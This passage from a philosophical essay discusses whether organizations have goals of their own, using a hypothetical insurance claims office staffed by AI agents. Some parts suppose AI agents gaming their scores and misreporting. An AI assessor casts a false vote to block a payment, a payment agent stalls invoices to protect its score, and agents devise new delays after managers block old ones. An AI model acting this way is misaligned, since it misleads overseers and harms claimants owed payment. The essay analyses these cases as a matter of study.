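Csaszar and Eklund offer a more mathematical way to reconcile coalitions with organizational goals. They start with each member's utility function, which assigns a number to each option based on how much the member likes it. They turn these numbers into probabilities that each member will approve a project, and combine the probabilities according to the organization's decision rule. They then work backwards to find the utility function that would lead a single decision-maker to make the same choices.

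Suppose two members each have an independent 50 percent chance of approving a project. If both must approve, the project has a 25 percent chance. If either can approve it alone, the chance is 75 percent. On the logistic curve that economists often use to relate utilities to choices, a utility of 0 means a 50 percent chance of approval, 25 percent corresponds to a utility of about −1.1, and 75 percent to about +1.1. Both members are indifferent, but the organization behaves like a single person who dislikes the project when it needs both votes and likes it when it needs only one.

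In general, Csaszar and Eklund find that requiring unanimity makes an organization more averse to risk, while letting any member approve a project makes it more inclined to take risks. Averaging the members' utilities would miss this effect. Their method also answers part of Drexler's complaint that there is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences. To predict what an organization will choose, we only need the rule it actually uses to combine them, even if that rule is neither standard nor ideal.

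The claims office in effect requires unanimity, because all three desks have to pass a file before the office pays a claim. If each desk independently returned 13.4 percent of the files that reached it, about 35 percent of claims would go back at least once. The office would look much more reluctant to pay than any single desk, but only because it runs three checks in a row.

Csaszar and Eklund say that their method resolves the contradiction between goals and coalitions. It shows that an organization can have a stable pattern of preferences that differs from every member's, but this doesn't prove that the organization wants anything. Two coins that both have to land heads also give a 25 percent chance, and we could calculate a utility for them in the same way. The calculation is more informative when it correctly predicts how an organization will respond to new projects, which is why Csaszar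 and Eklund call organizational utility functions meaningful. But they take the decision rule as given, whereas Cyert and March's participants may bargain over who gets to decide.

### Evidence from human firms

Later researchers have tested parts of this theory, mostly those about targets. Greve (2003) reviewed studies of how firms respond to their own results, including his analysis of Japanese shipbuilding. He found that firms quickly make fewer changes when results are good but are slow to make more when results are poor. If the claims office behaves the same way, it may stop looking for better methods soon after its desks reach their targets, and it might respond slowly when complaints eventually show up as a poor result.

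*Content and process* reports that firms in turbulent environments pay more attention to their own past results, while those with more centralized decisions pay more attention to other firms. The weights in Cyert and March's rule therefore differ between firms. If an insurer's head office compares all its claims offices, a rise in one office's targets might spread to the others more quickly than if each office judged itself only by its own record.

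Some evidence also suggests that firms attend to goals one at a time. In a 2008 study that *Content and process* describes, Greve found that firms reacted to poor results on a less important goal only when they were doing well enough on a more important one. Gaba and Greve (2019) found a more complicated pattern among airlines. Low profits made airlines respond more strongly to safety problems, even though they had to pay for safety by replacing aircraft models with poor records. Their explanation is that safety took priority because an airline already in trouble might not survive an accident.

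Having more goals can also make each one harder to achieve. Obloj and Sengul (2020) found that firms were less likely to improve on a given measure when they pursued more goals at once. This held for market share, costs and exports, but not for revenue or profit margins. The result fits Cyert and March's picture of goals competing for attention, although a single decision-maker with too much to do might have the same difficulty.

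The evidence about coalitions themselves is thinner. Zhang and Greve (2019) found that decision-makers with similar experience formed coalitions, recruited neutral colleagues as allies and strongly influenced their firms' decisions. Desai (2016) argued that poor results give a company's board more influence and force its top managers to compromise. Both papers suggest that we can predict some decisions better from who has allied with whom than from what the firm wants. But *Content and process* calls empirical research on coalition formation "sparse", and Csaszar and Eklund note that later research has largely neglected conflict inside firms. The studies also concern people, who can form friendships or threaten to resign, so their findings may not apply to AI agents.

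Gibbons describes a similar gap in organizational economics. Economists now have many models of March's idea that people in organizations use information strategically to influence one another's beliefs. Gibbons contrasts this with Simon's main interest in how an organization can make better decisions than its members could alone. March's work raises the opposite question of why organizations can seem less rational than their members. Part of the answer is that members with conflicting interests often can't make binding agreements, so a result that looks foolish from outside may be the best they can reach.

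Economists have made less progress on coalitions. Cyert and March observed that a manager can't "treat the organization as a simple instrument" and has to spend time managing the coalition inside the firm. Gibbons writes that in most economic models, the boss makes a decision and it happens. Some economists have modeled dissent and power struggles, but only recently. The insurer's managers also assumed that their decisions would be carried out when they told the claims office to settle valid claims promptly but scored its agents on other things.

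## The case that some groups are agents in their own right

Simon allowed organizations to have goals only in a modest sense, because someone inside the organization must already be working to the goal in question. Some philosophers go further and argue that an organization can believe or want something that none of its members believes or wants. They attribute such attitudes to the way the organization makes decisions, not to a mind separate from its members.

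Peter French defended an early form of this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company has an internal decision structure with two parts, a chart of who holds which position and a set of rules for which decisions count as the company's own. Suppose three executives vote for Gulf Oil to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons, but if they hold the right positions, follow the right procedure and act in line with established policy, French would say that Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for reasons of its own. He denied that a large company's policy is usually just what its current directors want.

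On French's account, the claims office intentionally asks claimants for documents, because its procedures authorize intake agents to do so. But no policy mentions wearing claimants down, so the office doesn't intend that. An individualist could accept this as a convention about whose decisions we credit to a company. To show that the company has attitudes of its own, French's successors needed a case where its attitudes differ from those of the people who vote. Christian List and Philip Pettit found one and made it central to their book *Group Agency* (2011).

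### What List and Pettit require of an agent

List and Pettit count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and acts to bring things into line with those motivations. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. What an agent is made of doesn't matter as long as its parts play the right roles, so both a brain and a group of people could qualify. List and Pettit also follow Dennett in treating a system as an agent when this is the best way to interpret its behavior.

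An agent must also be reasonably rational. Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency* that List and Pettit set three kinds of standard: an agent's beliefs should fit the evidence, its attitudes should be consistent with one another, and it should act on them. So the claims office should recognize a flood when the evidence shows there was one. It shouldn't hold both that a policy covers flooding and that the policy excludes all water damage. When it decides to pay, one of its members has to release the money.

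Pettit thinks many familiar organizations meet such requirements. Pettit (2023) divides group agency into five elements and counts states as group agents. But groups have particular trouble with consistency, even when every member is perfectly consistent.

### Three assessors and one claim

Suppose the claims office sends large claims to a panel of three AI assessors. The panel should pay if and only if the policy covers the loss and the loss is documented. The assessors read the same file and reach these views:

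| | Does the policy cover the loss? | Is the loss documented? | Should the office pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assessor applies the rule correctly, but the majority's answers contradict it. Two assessors think the policy covers the loss and two think the loss is documented, but only A accepts both conditions.

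Legal scholars first noticed the discursive dilemma in courts with several judges, where most judges might find that a contract was valid and most might find that the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not liable. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) argued that the dilemma can affect any group that has to answer connected questions.

A group can disagree with its members even more sharply than this. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has the support of two workers, so if the company decides by majority vote on each condition, it will make the sacrifice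 anyway.

The questions can come up at different meetings. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently say. An AI-run organization whose agents keep records could face the same problem, because one panel of agents may have to make a decision that fits conclusions other agents reached months earlier.

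### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of a short list of requirements. In the wording of their 2011 book, which Moen quotes, there are four:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' answers, as long as each member's answers are consistent and complete.
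- **Collective rationality.** The group's own answers are consistent and complete.
- **Anonymity.** Every member's answers have equal weight, so it doesn't matter who gave which answers.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and depends on them in the same way for every question.

The original paper listed only three conditions because it treated collective rationality as part of what the rule had to produce. The paper also required the group to accept whatever follows logically from what it accepts. The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that judges whether each of two separate statements is true and whether both are.

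The panel of assessors is enough to show why the theorem holds. Under anonymity and systematicity, a rule can take account only of how many members accept each statement. Three statements have exactly two supporters each:

1. The policy covers the loss.
2. The loss is documented.
3. It is not the case that the policy covers the loss and the loss is documented.

The panel must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of the third statement, that the policy covers the loss and the loss is documented. But the panel has rejected the statement that the policy covers the loss. The same reasoning rules out a two-thirds or unanimity rule, because it doesn't assume majority voting.

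We can extend the proof to larger odd-numbered panels by adding assessors in pairs, one who says yes to both conditions and one who says no to both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so their support remains equal. On an even-numbered panel, the assessors can split equally over whether both conditions hold. A rule that counts only supporters must then accept both answers, which is inconsistent, or neither, which leaves the question open.

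### Giving up one of the conditions

A group that wants consistent answers therefore has to drop a condition. It could drop universal domain if the assessors could always be arranged from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of assessors, the majority's answers would then match those of the assessor in the middle, who is consistent. But List and Pettit see no good reason to expect such alignment, even among experts who have discussed the issue.

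The office could drop anonymity by letting a chief assessor decide. Its views would then be the chief's, and it would lose what the other assessors know. It could also leave some questions unanswered. If a group votes on *k* questions and accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it, its answers can't contradict one another. With three questions, more than two-thirds must agree, which on a panel of three means all three members. Our panel isn't unanimous on any question, so it would never decide the claim.

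List and Pettit prefer to drop systematicity, so that the group can treat some questions differently from others. Under a premise-based procedure, the assessors vote on coverage and documentation, and those votes determine whether the office pays. The panel in the table would pay, although two of its three assessors think it shouldn't. The workers in the electrocution case would buy the guard, although all of them oppose it. In both cases, the group's view on the final question no longer depends on how many members hold that view.

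Under a conclusion-based procedure, the vote on payment takes priority, so our panel would refuse to pay. It would then need a further rule to decide whether to reject coverage or documentation. Under a distance-based procedure, the panel adopts the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to the members' answers overall. Here the complete sets of A, B and C tie at four changes each, so this procedure also needs a further rule.

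Pettit has also recommended a more flexible approach in which members vote, discuss any inconsistency they notice and vote again. An AI panel could easily do this, but the result would be weaker evidence of an independent group agent, because the discussion might just be bargaining among the members. List and Pettit's argument is clearer when a fixed procedure assigns the group a view that its members didn't choose.

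### Fixing a group's view by its members' views

Two groups whose members have identical views can reach different conclusions if they follow different procedures. Suppose the insurer has two offices, each with a panel like A, B and C. The office that puts the reasons first pays the claim, and the one that puts the conclusion first refuses it. The assessors' beliefs can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both offices. According to List and Pettit, this gives a group a kind of autonomy from its members.

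*Group agency and supervenience* still accepts that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions. It argues that those attitudes depend on all the members' full sets of judgments taken together. The group's view on a statement generally can't depend only on what members think about that statement.

Suppose C now agrees with B that the policy covers the loss but that the loss isn't documented. The votes on payment are the same as before, with A in favor and B and C against. But under the premise-based procedure, the panel now refuses to pay, because two of the three assessors say the loss isn't documented. So to predict what the office will conclude, we need to know the assessors' answers to all the questions and the procedure that combines them, not just their votes on payment.

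List and Pettit deny that we can translate an organization's view on a question into its members' views on that question, but they accept that an organization consists only of its members and their arrangement. These claims are compatible because the assessors' judgments and the way the office combines them are enough to determine the office's view.

Other philosophers doubt parts of this combination. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, calls it unstable because she thinks individuals as well as groups have to achieve rational unity by effort. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* suggests that a group's rational beliefs may not need to depend on its members' rationality in this way. Systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of its members' habits of behavior may be enough. The notes that circulate in the claims office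 might provide such feedback, but we would still have to show that they make the office's beliefs more rational.

### A goal that every member opposes

The discursive dilemma applies to desires as well as beliefs, so it could give an AI-run organization a goal that none of its members has. Suppose three AI planners set an insurer's payment policy. They agree to slow payments if and only if the insurer's reserves are low, slower payments would rebuild them, and the regulator would allow it. One planner doubts that reserves are low, another doubts that slower payments would help, and the third expects the regulator to object, so all three oppose slowing payments. But if they vote on each condition separately and let the results determine the policy (a premise-based procedure), each condition passes by two votes to one and the insurer adopts slower payments as its policy.

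If other agents then carry out the policy and find new ways to delay payments when managers block the old ones, the insurer seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions for pursuing a goal. This is probably the clearest way their theory supports the warning about AI-run organizations. Anyone who reads the record of votes could see how the goal arose, and managers could remove it by changing the procedure.

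The agents in the original claims office never voted on delay or on reasons for it, so List and Pettit's argument doesn't show that the office has a goal of avoiding payment. To apply their conditions for agency, we would need evidence that the office as a whole tracks payouts and adjusts its behavior to reduce them.

It is also less clear how an organization of this kind would become an agent. List and Pettit mostly discuss groups whose members intend to act together as one agent. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a puzzle in Pettit's account of how this happens. The members become a group agent by committing to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how they could make that commitment together unless they were already an agent. Outsiders could avoid the puzzle by setting up the procedure for reasoning collectively themselves, as the insurer's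 managers can. A group agent could then exist because managers built it, without the AI agents ever deciding to form one.

### Moen's objection about strategic votes

Lars Moen accepts the theorem and List and Pettit's general approach to agency, but he objects that they overlook how members are likely to behave once they know the procedure. An assessor's vote may not reflect the assessor's beliefs. If members can get the result they want by misreporting their views, what they want explains the result, and we don't need to treat the group as an agent.

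Assessor B thinks that the policy covers the loss but that the loss isn't documented, so B thinks the office shouldn't pay. If everyone votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, the office pays. If B cares more about stopping the payment than about having the office record the right view on coverage, B can vote that the policy does *not* cover the loss. Together with C's honest vote, this gives a majority against coverage, and the office refuses to pay. The office's answers are now consistent with each other.

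Two of the three assessors believe that the policy covers the loss, but someone who looks only at the office's records would conclude that the office refused because the policy didn't cover it. To understand the decision, we have to know what B wanted and why B misreported a belief.

Moen identifies three conditions that must hold for a discursive dilemma to arise:

1. No majority of members answers yes to everything, or no to everything.
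2. Among the members with mixed answers, no majority gives the same set of answers.
3. The members with mixed answers vote honestly.

Our panel meets the first two conditions, but B's false vote violates the third. Moen expects such violations to be common, because members often care about some questions more than others. He distinguishes members who care about the outcome from those who care about the reasons. If B and C both care about the outcome, they can misreport their views on coverage and documentation to make the premise-based panel refuse to pay. If they instead care about the reasons, they can vote honestly under that procedure, and the panel pays.

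The same preferences lead to the same results under a conclusion-based procedure. If B and C care about the outcome, they honestly vote against payment. If they care about the reasons, Moen expects them to vote for payment, contrary to their beliefs, so that the panel will accept the reasons they each consider important. In these cases, the result depends on what the members care about, not on the procedure. This directly challenges List and Pettit's argument for autonomy, which relied on evidence that different procedures could give different results when members' views were the same.

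Strategic voting can also make a group's beliefs false. Moen describes a three-member political party that will support cutting greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts that emissions cause global warming, that cuts won't harm the economy, and that cuts won't intolerably restrict liberty. Two members oppose the cuts, one because of the economy and the other because of liberty. To make sure the party opposes them too, both vote against all three statements, so the party officially denies that emissions cause warming even though every member knows they do.

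An individual can also hold false beliefs, but we can usually explain them by misleading or missing evidence. Here the evidence was easy to find, and all the members had understood it. If we treated the party as a rational agent that tries to form true beliefs, we would expect the opposite result. Moen gives an earlier version of this argument in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), where he says that it depends on individuals not being made up of several agents themselves. Otherwise, a person's beliefs might face the same problem.

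### How much strategic voting explains

Moen's argument is convincing for B's vote, but his claim that procedures make no difference depends on members caring about the same kind of thing. Suppose B only wants to stop the payment, while C mainly wants the office to record that the loss is documented. Under the premise-based procedure, B votes against coverage, C votes honestly, and the office refuses to pay. Under the conclusion-based procedure, C has a reason to vote for payment, because a refusal might lead the office to deny that the loss is documented, and with A's support the office pays. The procedures therefore produce different results even though the assessors' beliefs and preferences are the same.

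Moen shows that strategic votes keep a panel consistent when its members care about different things, but the procedure still matters, so List and Pettit could still say that the members' individual attitudes are only part of the explanation. An individualist could answer that the procedure is just part of the situation in which each assessor decides how to vote. As with roles and scores, the two sides may then agree about how the result came about but disagree about whether to call it the group's own attitude.

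The example of the planners who adopted delay is especially vulnerable to Moen's objection. All the planners oppose the policy, and any one of them could stop it by voting against a condition they accept. The planner who doubts that reserves are low, for example, could say that the regulator would object, which would give that view a majority. The planners have to report their views honestly, or at least not think ahead about the result, for the insurer to end up with a goal they all oppose. An organization of very honest AI agents would therefore be more likely to acquire such a goal than one whose agents try to control the outcome.

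### Whether a group can encourage honest votes

List and Pettit knew about strategic voting and looked for ways to prevent it. A procedure is strategy-proof if no member can get a preferred result by voting dishonestly, which depends partly on what the members want. A stronger condition is that no member could change the result by misreporting a view, whatever they wanted. Franz Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that, for connected questions, any rule that meets this condition and some basic requirements must make one member a dictator. Such a rule would not help the case for group agents, because the group's attitudes would be the dictator's.

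One solution is to match the procedure to what the members care about. If they all care about the reasons, they have no incentive to lie under the premise-based procedure, and if they all care about the outcome, voting on the outcome removes that incentive. But Moen points out that this prevents strategic voting without restoring the group's autonomy, because the members' preferences still determine what the group concludes.

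List and Pettit also suggest changing what members want. If every assessor wanted only to answer each question truthfully, the dilemma would arise and the procedure would settle it. For people, they propose a culture in which members approve of honesty and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen thinks this requires members to know one another's real views, to want one another's approval, and to disapprove when someone votes dishonestly. He doubts that members would disapprove, since a majority may like the result of a dishonest vote.

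Managers have other options with AI assessors because they choose how to score them. They could check a sample of files and score each assessor separately on its answers about coverage and documentation, which would give B less reason to misreport coverage. A score based only on whether the office paid the right claims would give B a reason to misreport whenever the others seemed likely to make a mistake. Hiding the other assessors' votes wouldn't solve this problem, because if B only wants to stop payment, voting against both conditions can never make payment more likely, however the others vote.

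### Pettit's answer to the charge of fiction

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit distinguishes three versions of a broader objection, that group agents aren't real. The first is that we speak metaphorically when we attribute beliefs or goals to a group. The philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that if we call the industrial working class determined to resist a law, we just mean that most industrial workers are. This may be true of the working class, which has no procedure for making decisions. But if we say that a company decided to buy a safety guard that all its owners voted against, we can't mean that most of the owners decided to buy it.

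According to the second version, what seems to be a group agent is really some person or set of people whose decisions count for everyone. Thomas Hobbes, for example, thought that a crowd becomes a single person when its members authorize one representative to speak for them. Pettit can agree that this describes some groups, such as an office that does whatever its chief assessor decides. But it doesn't describe a premise-based panel, whose final view may be one that no member or majority holds.

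The third version is that our best explanations of social life don't need group agents, even if mentioning them is sometimes convenient. Pettit answers that we can't work out a group's view on a question from its members' views on that question, so an explanation in terms of individuals may be too complicated to use. List and Pettit compare explaining a group's behavior by the group's own attitudes to predicting a person's behavior from beliefs and desires instead of from the physical details of the brain.

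In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) has since asked whether group agency is a fiction after all. If people vote strategically, an explanation in terms of individuals may be simpler and more accurate than one in terms of the group. This objection mainly challenges Pettit's third answer. The first two depend less on honest votes, since even a panel whose members vote dishonestly can have a procedure that makes its decisions more than a summary of individual opinions. But they show only that people aren't speaking metaphorically or referring to a hidden leader when they attribute a view to the panel. To show that the panel is an agent, Pettit still needs the third answer, that treating it as one explains what it does.

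### What the argument assumes about members

The theorem is about rules for combining answers, so it doesn't depend on whether members are honest, selfish or even human. The claim that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions doesn't depend on their honesty either, as long as we count the votes they actually cast. But whether the group's view ever differs from its members' views depends on several facts about the members.

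The dilemma arises only when the assessors disagree in particular ways. Universal domain requires a rule to handle every possible combination of views, but some combinations may never occur. If all three assessors are copies of the same language model and receive the same file and instructions, they may agree on nearly every claim, and the majority's views will then almost always be consistent. Managers who use different models, or give each assessor different documents, would probably see the dilemma more often.

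Members also have to be honest enough for the procedure to matter in the way List and Pettit describe. Moen's examples show that a single false vote can reverse a panel's decision. How often this happens depends on the group, and people on a tenure committee may be a poor guide to how AI assessors would vote.

Finally, members have to carry out what the group decides. If the panel approves a claim but a payment agent keeps querying the invoice to protect its own score, we can't use the panel's view to predict what the office will do. A voting procedure can make an organization's stated conclusions consistent without making its conduct match them.

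## Attributing goals because doing so predicts behavior

An organization's official conclusions can be a poor guide to what it does, so some philosophers judge its goals by its conduct. If the best way to predict what the claims office will do is to assume that it wants to avoid paying, they would count that as a reason to think it has that goal. Some hold that having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

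The approach comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out a chess computer's next move from its circuits. From the design stance, we assume that it will run its program as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, we assume that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, so we expect a good move. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs.

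We can attribute goals to almost anything. Dennett once told an audience that they could interpret his lectern as a rational being that wanted above all to stay where it was. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay there, so Dennett required an interpretation to give us predictive power that we didn't have before. "The office returns 35 percent of claims because it wants to return 35 percent" fails this requirement. "The office will find another way to delay if managers limit its requests" might meet it.

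### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs exist or are only a convenient way of talking. He compared them to centers of gravity, which are abstract points that help physicists represent real forces. He contrasted these with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use. Dennett thought beliefs were more like centers of gravity, and called his position "mild realism".

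To explain what makes an abstraction worth taking seriously, Dennett printed rectangles of 900 dots. Alternating blocks of black and white formed five black bars in each, and random noise changed some of the dots. Listing every dot in a rectangle takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits if there is little noise, but if there is a lot, the exceptions take up more bits than the description saves. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

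The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each prediction. Both can get rich, and there may be no reason to call one right and the other wrong.

Observers of the claims office could be in the same position. One observer might assume the office is trying to hold payouts down, while another works out how each desk's score will affect its next step. The first can predict quickly but gets some predictions wrong, and the second has to keep track of three groups of agents. If both predict better than someone who expects last month's figures to continue, both have found a real pattern by Dennett's standard.

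Dennett's most elaborate example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. These rules are enough to build a working computer, although it would need about ten trillion cells. If the computer ran a chess program, we could predict its next move by applying the rules to every cell through a few hundred thousand steps. We could also assume that it was trying to achieve checkmate and work out a likely move in our heads, which would be far quicker but sometimes wrong.

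Only the rules drive the cells toward checkmate, so the example shows how we can attribute a goal to a whole system without adding a force to it, which helps answer the charge of reification. But the chess player also contains a program that evaluates positions, while the claims office may contain nothing that evaluates total payouts.

This difference would have mattered to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that the order we see in people's behavior must come from structures in the brain that represent what they believe and want. Dennett replied that many small processes can together produce an order that none of them contains, especially under selection. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. A follower of Fodor would search the claims office's notes for a plan to reduce payouts and find none, but a follower of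 Dennett could still attribute that goal to the office if doing so predicted its behavior well enough.

### Tollefsen's extension to organizations

In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies this approach to groups, using the example of Ford's response to a rise in gas prices. If we assume that Ford wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people will buy large vehicles, we can predict that it will discount them without knowing which executives will make the decision.

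*Interpreting Organizations* argues that something is an intentional agent if and only if we can interpret it, but connects this with having a rational point of view. An agent deliberates from this point of view, and authority and responsibility lie there too. According to the paper, organizations have one. In its example of a navy, the rules of engagement express this point of view and help explain why the navy's ships open fire.

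The claims office is a harder case for her account. Anyone who used its official instruction to predict its conduct over the past year would have done badly. Assuming that it aims to avoid payment might give better predictions, but the office has no panel, meeting or document in which reasons for and against that goal are weighed. If a goal has to belong to a point of view from which the organization deliberates, the office doesn't seem to have the goal of avoiding payment.

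A common objection is that such predictions are really about individuals. When a taxi turns toward the airport, we conclude that the driver wants to get there, not the taxi. Similarly, when we think we are predicting Ford, we may be predicting its executives. Somebody at Ford decides on the discounts, so the objection is plausible there. It is less plausible for the claims office, where nobody decided on the delays.

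Critics can still argue that we can already predict what the office will do from the desks' scores, so attributing a goal to the office adds as little as attributing one to the lectern. They would be wrong if, for example, delays reappeared at a desk whose score gave its agents no reason to delay, but otherwise they may be right.

### What follows from a successful prediction

If attributing a goal to the office predicts its conduct well for several years, realists would conclude that the goal is real. Tollefsen, in *Groups as Agents* (2015), argues that we should treat certain groups as agents and hold them morally accountable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* concedes that false theories sometimes explain a lot, but argues that explanatory power is some evidence that our attributions aren't simply false. If they were, lawyers, journalists and social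 scientists would be spreading falsehoods all the time.

This second point seems weak, because people knowingly use convenient falsehoods, such as "the sun goes down." The first point is stronger, but it only makes the goal more likely to be real. According to Moen, List is also more cautious than Dennett, treating successful attribution as a good indication that a group is an agent rather than as all that being an agent involves.

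Fictionalists would conclude that the goal is useful to talk about but not real. Moen points out that scholars of international relations often model countries as agents, so that one country's defense spending depends on its "beliefs" about another's, though most of them don't think countries really are agents. He accepts that a group can behave predictably enough to make commitments. But he adopts Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behavior. On that principle, if the members' aims explain what the group does, we have no need to attribute a goal to the group as well.

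Moen adds in *Groups as fictional agents* that members can control a group by setting its agenda as well as by voting strategically. If Assessor B sets the agenda for the panel of three and puts only the payment to a vote, the panel refuses to pay. If B instead asks for votes on coverage and documentation, the panel pays. An observer who attributes either decision to the panel's own reasoning will miss B's part in it.

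Moen also rejects List and Pettit's comparison of a group's members to the neurons in a brain, because members are strategic agents. Neurons don't adjust their signals to steer the brain toward a conclusion they prefer. This objection works well for panels and committees but less well for the claims office, where the agents pursue their own scores and take no interest in the office's total payouts. In this respect, they are more like neurons than B is.

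The principle of parsimony is also hard to apply because simplicity can be measured in different ways. Moen uses the principle to limit how many minds we believe in, and by that measure an account of the desks alone is simpler. Dennett's test measures the length of a description, and describing the office as having a single goal could be shorter than describing three desks, their scores and their effects on one another.

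Moen used the example of the party that denied global warming to argue that treating a group as an agent can make its behavior unintelligible. But when a stroke patient's behavior stops making sense, we also look to the brain for an explanation, and we don't conclude that the patient's earlier beliefs weren't real. Treating a group as an agent can fail to explain its behavior, but how often it fails matters more.

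Others would conclude that there is nothing more to dispute. If two people agree about what the office will do, including what it would do if managers changed the scores or replaced the agents, it's hard to see what they still disagree about. A fictionalist might answer that when predictions based on the goal conflict with predictions based on the members, we should trust the ones based on the members. But this is a claim about which predictions will be correct, so we can test it without first deciding whether the goal is real.

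### A formal test for a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a formal test that starts from this predictive approach. They don't claim that successful prediction is all there is to agency, so realists and fictionalists could both use the test.

The models have two layers. One contains events, such as a claim arriving, an assessor returning it and the office paying. The other contains the mechanisms behind these events. The mechanism behind an assessor's decisions is a policy, such as "return any file without a receipt". A policy can change in response to other mechanisms. For example, an assessor might become stricter if managers punish wrong decisions more heavily.

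To decide whether a mechanism is an agent, we choose a utility function and a standard of rationality. The main standard that Jørgensen and colleagues use is best response. In their terms, a mechanism is an agent with utility *U* if, for every setting *c* of all the other mechanisms, its policy *s* satisfies

*E*[*U* given *s* and *c*] ≥ *E*[*U* given *s′* and *c*] for every alternative policy *s′*,

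where *E* stands for the expected value. An assessor that wants to avoid wrong decisions, for example, has to choose the policy that best avoids them under every scoring system and every way the other desks might behave. Choosing well under the current arrangements isn't enough.

This definition counts too many things as agents if we can choose any utility function. Suppose *U* is 7 whatever happens. Every policy then does equally well, so every mechanism counts as an agent, including a broken stamp that marks every file "returned". Attributing this goal to the stamp leads to no false predictions, but only because the goal is compatible with any behavior.

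Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial if its behavior in the same immediate circumstances differs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The broken stamp fails this test because it does the same thing whatever managers change. An assessor passes if it would return a given file under one scoring system and accept it under another.

Even with this requirement, a desk that switched between strict and lenient policies for no sensible reason whenever managers changed the scores would count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility, because its behavior responds to the change and every response has the same utility. To learn anything from the attribution, we also have to choose a utility function that rules out some of the ways the desk could have responded.

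### Comparing a group with a single agent

The next step is to ask whether a simple model with one agent can replace a detailed model with several. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, which compares what the two models predict about the effects of interventions. Each variable in the simple model stands for a separate set of variables in the detailed one. One translation, *τ*, summarizes detailed outcomes, and another, *ω*, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention *y* that *ω* covers,

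*P*(*τ*(detailed outcome) after *y*) = *P*(simple outcome after *ω*(*y*)).

In the claims office, the detailed model might contain three desks, and the simple one a single office that chooses how long claimants wait. Suppose managers limit each claim to one request for documents. The detailed model might predict an average wait of 38 days once every desk has adjusted. In the simple model, we would represent the limit as a change in the office's circumstances and let the office choose its best response. A valid simple model would give every possible wait the same probability as the detailed model does, and therefore the same average. It would also have to match the detailed model when managers do nothing.

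For the abstraction to be strong, every possible setting of a mechanism in the simple model must also correspond to something someone could do in the detailed one. Any change to the office in the simple model must then be one that some change at the desks could bring about.

### A goal that neither part has

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a valid abstraction exists for actor-critic programs, a well-known kind of learning program. The critic aims to forecast accurately the reward that each action will bring, and the actor aims to pick an action with a high forecast. The whole program seems to pursue the reward, although neither part aims at the reward itself.

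In the simplest version, the actor chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the world ends up in state 0 or state 1. Suppose the chance of a reward is 20 percent in state 0 and 80 percent in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with a probability of 30 percent, and action 1 does so with a probability of 60 percent. The critic's most accurate forecasts are

- action 0: (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38
- action 1: (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.56

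so the actor picks action 1. If the world changes and action 1 leads to state 1 only 10 percent of the time, its forecast falls to 0.26 and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every combination of probabilities, so the single agent is a strong abstraction of the two parts.

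The result explains why the program as a whole clearly behaves as if it had an incentive to influence the state of the world, even though a standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Researchers had already suggested modeling the two parts as one agent, but hadn't explained why this was justified.

Under this behavioral definition, the proof refutes the claim that a system's goal must also be the goal of one of its parts. It doesn't show that such goals appear by accident, because programmers design the critic to track the reward. The proof also doesn't cover every intervention. If an engineer altered the critic so that it always favored action 0, the actor would pick action 0 however bad the results were. This change has no translation in the simple model, which has no critic.

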